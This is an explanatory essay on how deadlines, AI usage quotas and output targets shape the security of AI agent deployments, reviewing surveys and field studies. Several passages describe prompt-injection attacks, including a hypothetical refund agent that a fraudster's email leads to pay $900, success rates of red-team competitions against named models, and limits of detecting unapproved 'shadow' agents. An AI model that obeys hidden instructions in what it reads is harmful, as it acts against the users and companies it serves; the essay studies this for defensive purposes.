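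A few participants said they would respond to a tight deadline by postponing the release, and many more said they would fix the most severe problems first. Three said their response would depend mainly on what the client wanted. One said their startup used rewards, overtime and dedicated testers to meet strict deadlines without giving up necessary fixes. This is a rare mention of rewards in the study. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and a LinkedIn post, so the counts can't be read as rates for the industry.

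Deadlines were also the most frequently cited cause of technical debt in a much larger survey. Ramač, Mandić and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt*, analyzed 653 valid responses that research teams in six countries collected in 2018 and 2019. Participants described a case of technical debt from their own work and listed its causes. They cited deadlines 170 times, but that was only about 7% of the roughly 2,400 mentions of causes. Planning and management problems as a group, including deadlines, made up 30%.

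These planning and management problems were especially likely to lead to test debt, such as planned tests that nobody ran. Participants also named late delivery as the most common effect of technical debt. A team that takes shortcuts to meet one deadline may therefore miss the next, as in the capability trap. Ramač and colleagues counted no type of debt specific to security, so their survey supports the claim about shortcuts in general better than the one about security work.

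*What's behind tight deadlines?* (De Almeida, Treude and Kulesza, 2023) reports what 71 practitioners said about deadline pressure. One respondent imagined a team that could spend a week either on a feature worth 50 million in revenue over a year or on better tests. The respondent expected the finance department to push for the feature, because choosing the tests would hurt the quarter's results. Others complained that salespeople agreed dates with customers without asking the engineers, or that managers treated marketing events held on the same date every year as urgent surprises.

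In the same survey, 96% said that business decisions lead to technical debt at least to some extent. However, about two-thirds of the respondents had mainly technical jobs, and only 9% had purely business ones. The open question asked for examples of how business may contribute to technical debt, which invited engineers to criticize colleagues in sales and finance, so the answers may be one-sided.

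People may also prefer to blame deadlines and missing requirements, the two leading answers in the interviews, because somebody else is usually responsible for them. It is harder to admit to a lack of skill or interest. Still, less experienced participants in the Boufaied study more often pointed to a lack of expertise or supervision, so the answers are not merely self-serving, but I expect them to exaggerate the role of deadlines.

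Deadlines are also different from rewards, and a company that paid no bonuses could have the same deadlines. The pressures that de Almeida and colleagues describe come largely from competitors, customers, contracts and new laws, and they mention performance evaluation only as a topic for further research. Connecting the deadlines with the first view would require knowing what happens to employees who miss them, and whether anything happens to those who meet them by skipping a security check.

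### Deadlines measured in code

Researchers can study the code itself instead of relying on what developers say. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) examined 371 releases of eight open-source projects that publish new versions on a regular schedule. The researchers ran SonarQube, a code-scanning program, on the last version saved each day. SonarQube estimates how many minutes it would take to fix all the "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain. The researchers then measured how quickly this estimate rose or fell between consecutive releases.

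In four of the projects (GitLab, Home Assistant, Ansible and Kubernetes), debt built up faster as releases approached. This happened in 50% to 74% of the intervals between releases, depending on the project. The other four projects showed no clear pattern. They were all more than 200 months old, and the researchers suggest that mature projects give more attention to repaying debt. The researchers found no evidence that the deadlines caused the increases.

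The amount of code written may explain part of the pattern. At GitLab and Home Assistant, developers often saved the most changes in the week before a release, and Edbert and colleagues did not adjust the debt for the amount of code. A team that writes twice as much code in a week will probably add about twice as many code smells, even if it works as carefully as before. Code smells are also a poor guide to permissions. SonarQube's estimate would not change if the refund shop swapped the clerks' credential for the narrow one, because the code that uses them could be identical.

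Experiments on time pressure, which Edbert and colleagues review, have had mixed results. Mäntylä and colleagues asked 54 people to write test cases and review software requirements. Under time pressure, they worked more efficiently with no measurable loss of effectiveness. In two experiments, Basten and colleagues found that software quality was higher when unrealistic deadlines were more likely. A possible reason is that nobody looks bad for missing a deadline that hardly anyone can meet, so there is less to gain from a shortcut. If so, the harm comes more from the penalty for being late than from the shortage of time, which would fit the first view.

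These experiments used short tasks, and participants did not have to deal with the consequences of their work. Skipping security upkeep for a year can do more harm than rushing through an afternoon's work, so the results may not apply to teams that do so. A stronger test would compare the number of vulnerabilities in similar software that teams built with and without time pressure, then follow the software long enough to see which teams fixed them.

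### AI coding assistants and security awareness

Developers also leave out security when nobody is pressuring them. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding tool, running a model from 2025. One task was to build the part of a web service that updates a user's profile. The researchers left security out of the instructions to see whether the engineers would think of it themselves.

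At least 12 of the 14 engineers did not mention security in their first prompt, even though they had just been discussing it in the interview. The paper reports this number as 14 in several places and 12 in another. Only two engineers caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he had not considered.

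Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants shift thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a profile page by hand may think about who should be allowed to edit it while typing. With an assistant, that thought becomes a separate step after the code already works, which makes it easier to skip when time is short. In the two-task model, this would mean that security competes more directly with delivery than it used to.

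The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the assistants caused the omissions. Bappy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues that had one. There, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The low stakes may also have contributed to the omissions in the newer study. One engineer was satisfied with his result but said that "in actual job life" he wouldn't be.

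Most of the testimony about pressure to ship comes from one participant, a developer with four years' experience. He said many executives were "really pushing it too much without understanding the problems", and that people were putting AI-written code into production after little or no review. Another engineer blamed himself, saying he had become lazy with AI tools and no longer read the code line by line, though he thought the productivity gain was worth it. An employer's targets could encourage that habit, but he seems to have developed it without them.

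Some participants had instead limited what their AI agents were allowed to do, and had worked out these precautions without guidance from their employers. In the two-task model, such people have a high m (professional pride). A company that relies on professional pride will get security that varies widely from one engineer to the next.

### Knowingly shipping untested code

ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey by Tricentis, which sells software-testing tools and so has an interest in the result. Of the organizations surveyed, 60% ship untested code, down from 63% a year earlier. The survey found that 32% do so knowingly, mainly because their leaders press them to put speed before quality. Three in ten blamed the volume of AI-generated code, which had outgrown their capacity to test it.

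It is unclear whether the 32% is a share of all the organizations or only of those that ship untested code. If it is a share of all of them, more than half of those that ship untested code do so knowingly. Otherwise, only about 19% of all the organizations knowingly ship it. In 2025, 40% cited accidental slips in quality control. Unless Tricentis offered the same answer choices in both years, the difference doesn't show that companies have become more likely to ship untested code knowingly.

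The wording also covers very different conduct. A company that corrects one spelling mistake on its website without running a test has shipped untested code, and so has one that releases a whole payment system untested. A developer who skips a test and a director who has read about the risk and accepted it both act knowingly, but perhaps only the director had the authority to accept it. Leadership pressure is again the respondents' own explanation, and they have the same temptation to blame someone else.

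In the same survey, 44% of top executives thought their business was very prepared to run and govern AI agents in software development, but only 23% of the staff who test and operate software agreed, according to ITPro. These staff have some reason to stress how much work remains, but they are also closer to the systems. If they are right, many executives don't know about the debt their companies have.

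A company that tests all its code can still deploy an insecure agent. The refund shop could run every line of its agent's software on made-up orders and honest complaints, pass every test, and truthfully tell Tricentis that it ships no untested code. The fraudster's email would still work, because nobody had tested how the model responds to hidden instructions or checked what the clerks' credential would let the agent do.

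## Two opposing views: adoption pressure pays, or the fault lies in immature tools

The interviews suggest that pressure to deliver may lead people to skip security work, but the pressure may still be worthwhile. Executives who require their staff to use AI generally think it is, because they expect useful tools to go unused otherwise. Other observers doubt that management makes much difference, because nobody can yet fully secure an agent, even if their employer gives them plenty of time.

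### The case for requiring AI use

Accenture ties senior promotions to AI use, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, has publicly defended such rules by comparing AI to office computers. "No one would have said that requiring someone to use a computer is coercion," she told the podcast Rapid Response, adding that AI is now "how we do work". *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that she also denied the policy had come as a surprise. "We didn't go from zero to 'you won't get promoted' in a month," she said. She said the company had first spent three years getting people used to the technology and making it easy to use.

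The comparison with early internet adoption is better than it may look. Companies connected office computers to the internet long before they knew how to secure them, suffered years of viruses and break-ins, and mostly still gained more than they lost. But the comparison doesn't show how much of that damage they could have avoided by going a little more slowly.

Other executives have said less. Julia Liuson's "no longer optional" at Microsoft, for example, is more a statement of policy than an argument for it. The argument is that people do not take up useful tools unprompted, and that they become good at using them only with practice.

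To support the claim about take-up, Rogelberg cites a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 senior executives. Two-thirds of them used AI, but only for about an hour and a half a week. About 90% said it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. These figures fit both views. A defender of mandates would say that ninety minutes a week is too little to expect much from, while a skeptic would say that the executives used AI so little because it did little for them.

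The claim about practice is easier to defend. Suppose that learning to work with an agent takes an employee 30 hours over two months and then saves her two hours a week. She breaks even about 15 weeks after she finishes learning, and by the end of the year she is more than 50 hours ahead. But if her manager judges her on this quarter's output, she has good reason not to start. This is another capability trap, in which the neglected investment is learning to use AI. Requiring everyone to use the tools is one way out, so the theory used to argue against rewarding speed can also support rewarding adoption.

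Whether AI really saves two hours a week depends on the work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites one experiment in which programmers finished a well-defined task 55.8% faster with AI, and another in which experienced developers working on mature code took 19% longer when they used it. Both experiments used much weaker tools than those of late 2026.

Sweet also thinks many companies failed with AI because they added it to their existing ways of working, and that to benefit "you really have to be willing to rewire your company". If she is right, no employee can get this benefit alone, which strengthens the case for a decision from the top. Rewiring a company also makes security more important, because an agent at the center of a redesigned refund process needs access to the payment system, while one that summarizes documents needs little access.

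### The cost of waiting

Defenders of adoption pressure also point out that caution costs money. At the refund shop, two weeks of delay cost $5,000 in clerks' wages, so waiting a year for safer agents would cost about $130,000. With an agent using the clerks' broad credential, the expected loss to fraud was about $24,000 a year. If the only choices were to wait or to launch with that credential, the shop should launch.

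But the shop had a third choice, a two-week delay that would have cost $5,000 and avoided most of the $24,000. The argument about delay is strong against waiting for agents to become safe in general, but much weaker against a short wait for one fix, which is what a security engineer usually asks for.

Delay may also leave a company's defenses behind its attackers, who can use AI without anyone's approval. The technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. In the previous year, 55% had encountered phishing messages written with AI, while only about a quarter relied on AI to detect threats or respond to incidents (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). These figures are a good reason to give security staff better AI tools, but they support a weekly usage target for every developer only if some of that use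 goes into security.

### Failures as ordinary access errors

When an agent does damage, defenders of adoption pressure tend to blame whoever gave it too much access, as Amazon did after its December 2025 interruption. Cosgrove (2026) similarly argues, in the opinion article *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Administrators have long known that a script with too many rights can delete the wrong folder, and that the remedy is to give each program only the rights it needs. On this view, a firm whose agent does damage should fix its permissions and keep its adoption targets.

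Security staff partly agree. Markovic reports that those in the O'Reilly survey worried most about agents having excessive permissions or no clear owner, and that only 11% worried about prompt injection. Incident records also tend to support this view. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications for the third year running. But it acknowledged that injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based on recorded incidents alone, as Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third.

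OWASP explains the low count by saying that teams "fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. More may be starting to try, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

But the same error in setting permissions is more dangerous with an agent than with ordinary software. A conventional refund program with the clerks' credential would also have far too much access, but it could misuse that access only in ways its code allows. An agent can misuse it in any way an attacker can describe, such as paying a stranger $900 because of instructions in an email.

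### Prompt injection in 2026

People who blame immature tools think a firm with ideal incentives would still deploy insecure agents, because no one can reliably stop a model from following hostile instructions in the text it reads.

The broadest evidence comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in settings such as triaging email or fixing code. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to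 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a real-world rate.

The best models have since become much more resistant to known attacks. Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its later competitions, and Anthropic published results from it in September 2026. A single attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-try figure was 6.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Most models from rival companies fell between 24% and 53%, and the best rival model was at 9.2%.

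Attackers who adapt do much better. In another test that Anthropic reports, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of them, and in 18 when Anthropic turned on extra safeguards that scan incoming text for injected instructions. The test deliberately favored the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios. A real attacker would know less about the target and would risk detection with each try. The attacker broke Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in only 7 scenarios, so a company can't assume that a developer's most capable model is its safest.

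Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in November 2026 that the problem "is not solved". In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they set teams of attacking agents on 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood up to 320 tries in 66% of them. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, held out in 1%. The researchers switched off the defenses that Google's products add around the model. The attacking agents also tried to make the models take harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, which a model may resist less than an obvious theft.

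Kurakin and colleagues also found that the same target res

ists fewer attacks when the attacker uses a stronger model. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks within 150 tries when the attacker used that same model, but only 34% when the attacker used Gemini 4 Argon. An agent that passes a security test could therefore fail it later against a stronger attacker, even if the agent hasn't changed.

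Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers got through by the 200th attempt 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. Averages can hide this kind of variation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack and 63% for a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some situations are evidently much safer than others, and a company needs to know how safe its own is.

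The refund example assumed that one hostile email in twenty would succeed. At Fable 5.1's rate on known attacks, a thousand emails would yield about one payment of $900. At the adaptive attacker's 9.26% success rate without extra safeguards, they would yield about $83,000. Neither rate comes from a refund agent, and the second is almost certainly too high for a fraudster who has never seen the shop's system. The range is so wide that even a careful finance director would struggle to say what risk she was accepting. This is perhaps the best argument for blaming immature tools, because changing her bonus would not give her a better estimate.

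Nearly all these figures describe models in prepared scenarios, and much less evidence covers agents that companies use. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 production agents, of which only 11% reportedly withstood a single hostile document. One press report is weak evidence for such a low figure. A Gray Swan contest that pays people to attack production agent software may provide better evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

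Developers have not settled on a defense either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) covers research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, concludes that "no single safeguard is reliable" against the worst inputs.

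### Inherited permissions

An agent on an employee's laptop normally runs under that employee's account, so it can open whatever the employee can, without anyone having to decide to give it this access. The same is true of many connectors that link agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Canale and Soulis note the warning in MCP's documentation that a connector on the user's own machine "runs with your user account permissions".

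Companies have often given people more access than they need. This security weakness has usually done little harm, but agents make it more dangerous. A salesperson who can open every customer record may open twenty a day, and she would probably question an email asking her to export them all. An agent using her account could read the whole database in an afternoon, and a hidden instruction might be enough to make it do so.

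Narrowing that access is difficult even for a firm that wants to. Markovic reports Mike Loukides of O'Reilly as saying that today's login systems are built on the assumption that identities stay stable over time. The assumption fails when one agent passes work to another, because it is then hard to say whose permissions should apply. A company with no launch dates would still have this problem, though it would have more time to work on it.

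### Shadow agents

Some agents enter a company without any manager asking for them. Employees install or build these "shadow agents" without approval. Canale and Soulis think the typical employee who does this is well-intentioned, wants to be more productive and often doesn't know that a policy exists. Some employees write their own agent in a few dozen lines of code, which leaves no installed product for the IT department to find. Whether installed or built, the agent acts with its user's privileges, and nobody with the authority to accept the risk knows about it.

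In the paper, Canale and Soulis measured how well such agents can be detected, not how common they are. They wrote a Windows program, Agent Detector, and ran it five times on one laptop against 12 artificial agents. With ordinary user rights, it found every agent in at least three of the five runs. Two simpler rules, which look for a program that keeps an internet connection open and runs commands, also flagged three scripts that behaved like agents but used no AI, while Agent Detector flagged none of them. Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and detected one that worked intermittently in about a third of scans. The researchers had corrected the program after earlier runs of the same test, so the results partly confirm that those corrections worked.

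Separately, Canale and Soulis offer a model of how unapproved tools could multiply, since an agent can write scripts and automations, some of which may be agents too. Let X be the number of unapproved tools in a company. A share φ of them are agents that each create σ new tools a month, and a share δ disappears each month because the company removes them or people abandon them. Each of the A employees who use unapproved agents adds another ρ tools a month:

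next month's X = (1 − δ + σφ)·X + ρ·A

The number eventually levels off if σφ is smaller than δ, but grows exponentially if σφ is larger, even when no more employees join in. With δ at 0.05 and σφ at 0.10, for example, it grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within 14 months. If the company raises δ to 0.15 and every employee uses an unapproved agent that adds half a tool a month, the number settles at ten tools per employee.

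These values are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agents create more tools on their own, and they do not claim that any company is above the threshold. Their model shows why finding and removing tools matters, but it is not evidence that shadow agents are multiplying.

The paper relies on other people's data to show how common they are. A security vendor examined nearly 10,000 developers' machines and found at least one MCP connector on about half of them, including some that were missing from the company's inventory. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Most of that use probably involved chatbots, which can leak data but can't delete it.

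Shadow agents are evidence against the claim, made by defenders of mandates, that people don't adopt useful tools unprompted. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, also cited in the paper, 75% of knowledge workers already used generative AI at work, and 78% of AI users brought their own tools. Perhaps employees are reluctant to use the tools their employer has bought, rather than AI in general. If so, defenders of usage targets could instead argue that counting only approved tools might draw people away from unapproved ones. This is probably the best security argument available to the executives quoted here, but none of them has made it.

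### Replies from people who blame the rewards

People who blame the rewards can accept most of the argument about immature tools and still hold companies responsible for deploying them. Prompt injection had topped OWASP's list for three years, so a company that launched an agent in late 2026 could not claim to be surprised by it. Coker reports that OWASP advises companies to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's defenses, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Dehghantanha points out that the companies operating agents control the software around the model, whatever the model's weaknesses. The refund shop could set the $100 cap without solving prompt injection, and the cap would reduce the loss to a ninth whether one attack in a thousand succeeded or one in ten.

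This only partly answers the claim about ideal rewards. A cap works when the dangerous action is a payment of a known size. An agent that reads confidential files and writes emails is much harder to cap, because it needs both permissions to do its job. The safe choice may be not to launch such an agent, and a firm whose rivals have launched theirs will find that hard whatever it puts in its performance reviews.

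People who blame the rewards for shadow agents ask why employees wanted unapproved tools. Someone who installs an agent "to be more productive" may be responding to a boss who rewards output, even if nobody mentioned AI. Another cause, according to Canale and Soulis, is that departments need tools faster than the central IT team can supply them. However, the surveys found widespread unapproved use in 2024, before most of the usage targets and review criteria of 2025 and 2026, so those policies cannot have started the habit, though general pressure to produce more could have.

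Clear rules may matter more than either kind of pressure. Markovic reports that 17% of security staff at companies with a comprehensive AI policy told O'Reilly that unapproved AI use was widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. Loukides thinks people without guidance use whatever gets the job done. But companies that write thorough policies may also be more careful in other ways, and the respondents were judging policies their own teams may have written.

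### Where the views part

People who blame company incentives expect employees with a usage target to give agents more access, or check the agents' work less, than similar employees without one. Defenders of targets expect employees to become more skilled, with some padding their usage in ways that waste money but harm nobody. If immature tools are the main cause of failures, a target should increase failures only by putting more agents to work, and the failure rate per agent should stay about the same. Testing this requires counting both agents and failures, and few companies publish either number.

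Adoption pressure and a permissions mistake can both explain the same incident. The administrator at the refund shop made a plain access error because the holiday season was close. To judge whether pressure caused a known incident like this one, an investigator would have to ask whether he would have made the same error with two more weeks. Useful evidence could include an overridden warning, a check skipped to meet a deadline, or similar errors in teams that had no deadline. Without such evidence, an incident at a company with aggressive AI targets shows only that the targets and the incident occurred together.

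If rewards are the cause of insecure deployments, companies should reward security as well as speed, or let someone outside the project stop a launch. Defenders of adoption pressure would keep the targets and improve training and access control. People who blame immature tools would keep agents away from the most sensitive systems until safeguards improve, and would expect new bonuses to achieve little. All of them could support credentials with narrower permissions, but they disagree about whether an administrator will spend two weeks creating one while colleagues wait to launch.

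## What happens when firms set AI usage and output targets

Two research teams have obtained internal records from companies that set AI targets. One had the text of every query employees sent to an AI assistant, and the other had more than two years of code changes. Both could see whether employees' behavior changed after the company set its target, and the second could also see how much of the new code anyone reviewed.

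### A quota of 200 queries a month

The medical-device company with the 200-query requirement is in China, and Gong and colleagues call it MedTech Corp to protect its identity. On March 1, 2025, it gave about 5,000 salespeople, engineers, administrators and other office staff an AI assistant built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, using the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60.

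By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had sent the AI tool even one query. The chief executive's office then required every employee to send at least 200 a month. Employees who missed the quota once received a formal warning, and those who kept missing it paid a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share who had tried the assistant reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. Roughly 2,200 people used it for the first time within three months of the mandate. This is good evidence for the executives' claim that many people won't take up a new tool unprompted, although the assistant was only a month old and some of them would probably have tried it anyway. Every branch received the quota on the same day, so there is no comparison group to show how many. About 41% still hadn't sent a query after three months of possible fines.

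Most people who used the assistant stopped once they had met the quota. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Many also waited until the end of the month. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8%.

Gong and colleagues found that under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month, and they used a language model to judge whether each query had anything to do with work. The model mostly agreed with human judges on a sample of 1,000 queries.

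The true share of padding was probably higher, because an employee could change one word in a repeated query to make it count as new, and someone who asked forty questions about a product she already knew well would appear to be working. Still, 69% of the queries were new and had at least some connection to work, at a company where hardly anyone had used the assistant before the mandate. If the aim was to get people started, the mandate achieved much of it.

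### Halving the quota

Employees complained that 200 queries took too long, and in July 2025 headquarters cut the quota to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches treated it as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later that year, by December, and 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year. This confusion helped the researchers because people at the same company were working under two different quotas at the same time.

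Suppose that employees in one branch send 110 queries each in June, switch to the lower quota, and send 70 in July. In a branch that keeps the old quota, the number goes from 110 to 100. Queries fell by 40 in the first branch, but 10 of those would probably have disappeared anyway, perhaps because of summer holidays. The difference between the two changes, 30 queries, is the estimated effect of the lower quota. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Leaving out random error, Gong and colleagues applied it to all employees and months at once with this equation:

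queries = α + λ + β·L

Here α is the employee's usual level, and λ is whatever affected the whole company that month. L is 1 if the employee's branch has switched and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the effect of switching.

This method works even if the branches differ, because α accounts for any lasting difference between them. For example, a well-run branch may both act on memos quickly and sell more. The result would be wrong if the branches that switched had already been changing in some other way, but Gong and colleagues found no sign of this. Queries and sales followed similar paths in both groups before the switch, and neither a branch's staff nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. The researchers also shuffled the switching dates at random 1,000 times, and the real effects were far larger than the typical result from the shuffled dates.

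Halving the quota cut queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30%. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which is not a statistically significant change, but the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 12. The estimated loss of useful queries also grew when the researchers let each branch follow its own trend over time.

Employees also sent about 11 more queries a month that earned the top score for relevance to their work. A quarter of active users exceeded the new quota by more than 10%, compared with 5% under the old one. Some padding remained, with 18% of queries still repeated or off-task and 11% of active users sending exactly 100 queries.

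### The rise in sales

Gong and colleagues could measure individual results only for salespeople, more than 500 of them across eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by 7% when the quota fell, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The result held up when the researchers left out one branch at a time.

Saved time alone probably can't explain an effect this large. If a query takes three minutes, sending 29 fewer a month saves about an hour and a half, less than 1% of a full-time job. Gong and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Salespeople may have used the assistant for better purposes, and they may have stopped losing selling time to a last-minute rush to meet the quota. The rush would hurt sales more if they close many of their deals at the end of the month. The data do not show which explanation is right.

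The neglected work here was selling, which the company measured closely, whereas the two-task model predicts that people will neglect work nobody measures. A quota can evidently take time from other work even when that work is also measured. Security work usually isn't measured, so it seems more likely to lose time to a quota.

### A target to double code output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a target for output rather than AI use. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them. The paper does not describe any bonus or penalty for individual engineers. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212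 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. Output changed very little when the officer announced the goal.

He and colleagues also used a difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. Here the change being studied is a developer's first use of AI, rather than a branch's switch to the lower quota. The comparison group included 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main AI coding tools. By April 2026, developers who used AI were producing about 1.5 times as much as they otherwise would have. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 among both users and non-users, and the researchers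 can't tell how much of it was due to AI. Heavy users gained much more than light users, though productive developers may simply use AI more.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This suggests that developers weren't splitting one change into several small ones, which is the easiest way to cheat on such a target. They also weren't just adding routine updates, since new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked about one more day a month and somewhat more outside normal hours, but this extra work explains at most a fifth of the gain.

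This is quite good evidence against widespread gaming, although nobody measured the value of the additional code, and AI tools may write longer code than people for the same task. Perhaps there was less gaming than at MedTech because a pull request has to work and pass review, while MedTech's assistant would accept any question. A shared goal also gives each person less reason to cheat than a fine does. Other firms will probably see smaller gains, because this company was an especially favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

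### Reviewers with twice the load

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI programs, which read the code and comment on it, rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review shortly after the company set the target.

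Human reviews also became less thorough. People commented on 39% of pull requests at the start of the study and 21% by the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

For every 100 pull requests the company handled before the target, it handled 310 by the end. The number with no human reviewer grew roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, even though people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before.

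Waiting times across the company recovered in 2026, mainly because fewer pull requests received comments from a person. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours to complete, compared with at least 63 hours before volume rose.

He and colleagues found no drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks are reasonable for code that visibly fails but much weaker for security, because a team reverses a change only when someone notices a problem. Nobody at the refund shop would have reversed the change that gave the agent the clerks' credential, since the refunds were going through. If careful reviewers catch fewer problems because they have less time, reversals may even fall.

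Automated review may be better than a tired colleague at finding certain flaws, and it can cover every change. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to test whether it is good enough to replace human review. The company may also have understood and accepted the risk, in which case its decision would not count as insecure deployment. He and colleagues do not report how the company decided.

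It is hard to know how much of this the target caused, because more code needs more review whether or not anyone set a goal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers, and does not group them by whether they had targets. In these organizations, too, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, including on pull requests with no detectable use of AI. Among the paper's "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many coding agents, the share of merged pull requests with a human review fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. So the strain on reviewers is not specific to companies with a doubling target. But a target that counts merged pull requests counts one that nobody read the same as one that a colleague studied for an hour, so it gives a company little reason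 to slow down as the strain grows.

### What token spending measures

Some companies have set targets for spending on AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce, which sells business software, set minimum monthly amounts. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also favors heavy spending. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). "Keep doing it. No limit," Bosworth told Forbes.

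Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely spending follows output at JetBrains, which makes software development tools and employs some of the researchers. They compared how many tokens 404 engineers used in coding agents with how many commits (saved sets of code changes) those engineers made over five weeks in the summer of 2026. JetBrains had no spending target, so the engineers had little reason to inflate their use.

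Even so, token use was only weakly connected to the number of commits. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use near the top of the range was 39 to 240 times that near the bottom. Much of this variation arose because some engineers consistently used agents far more than others.

At that rate, spending ten times the usual amount is associated with about 35% more commits. Bosworth may be right about the one exceptional engineer he described, but he may also have the cause backwards, since a very productive engineer can find more for agents to do. A company is unlikely to get the same gain from everyone by raising a spending target.

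Some of the spending may have produced value that commits don't measure. In a survey at the same company, technical staff reported using the coding agents for other work, such as research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two-fifths of token spending did not vary with the number of commits. Their records don't show whether an agent was investigating something useful or repeating steps without making progress.

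Token counts are also easy to inflate. An agent resends much of the earlier conversation with every request, and the typical request contained about 400 times as many tokens as the reply. An engineer can therefore raise the count by keeping one session going. Changing models can also raise it, since engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model. Agarwal and colleagues advise companies to use token spending for accounting at most, and not to judge engineers' output by it.

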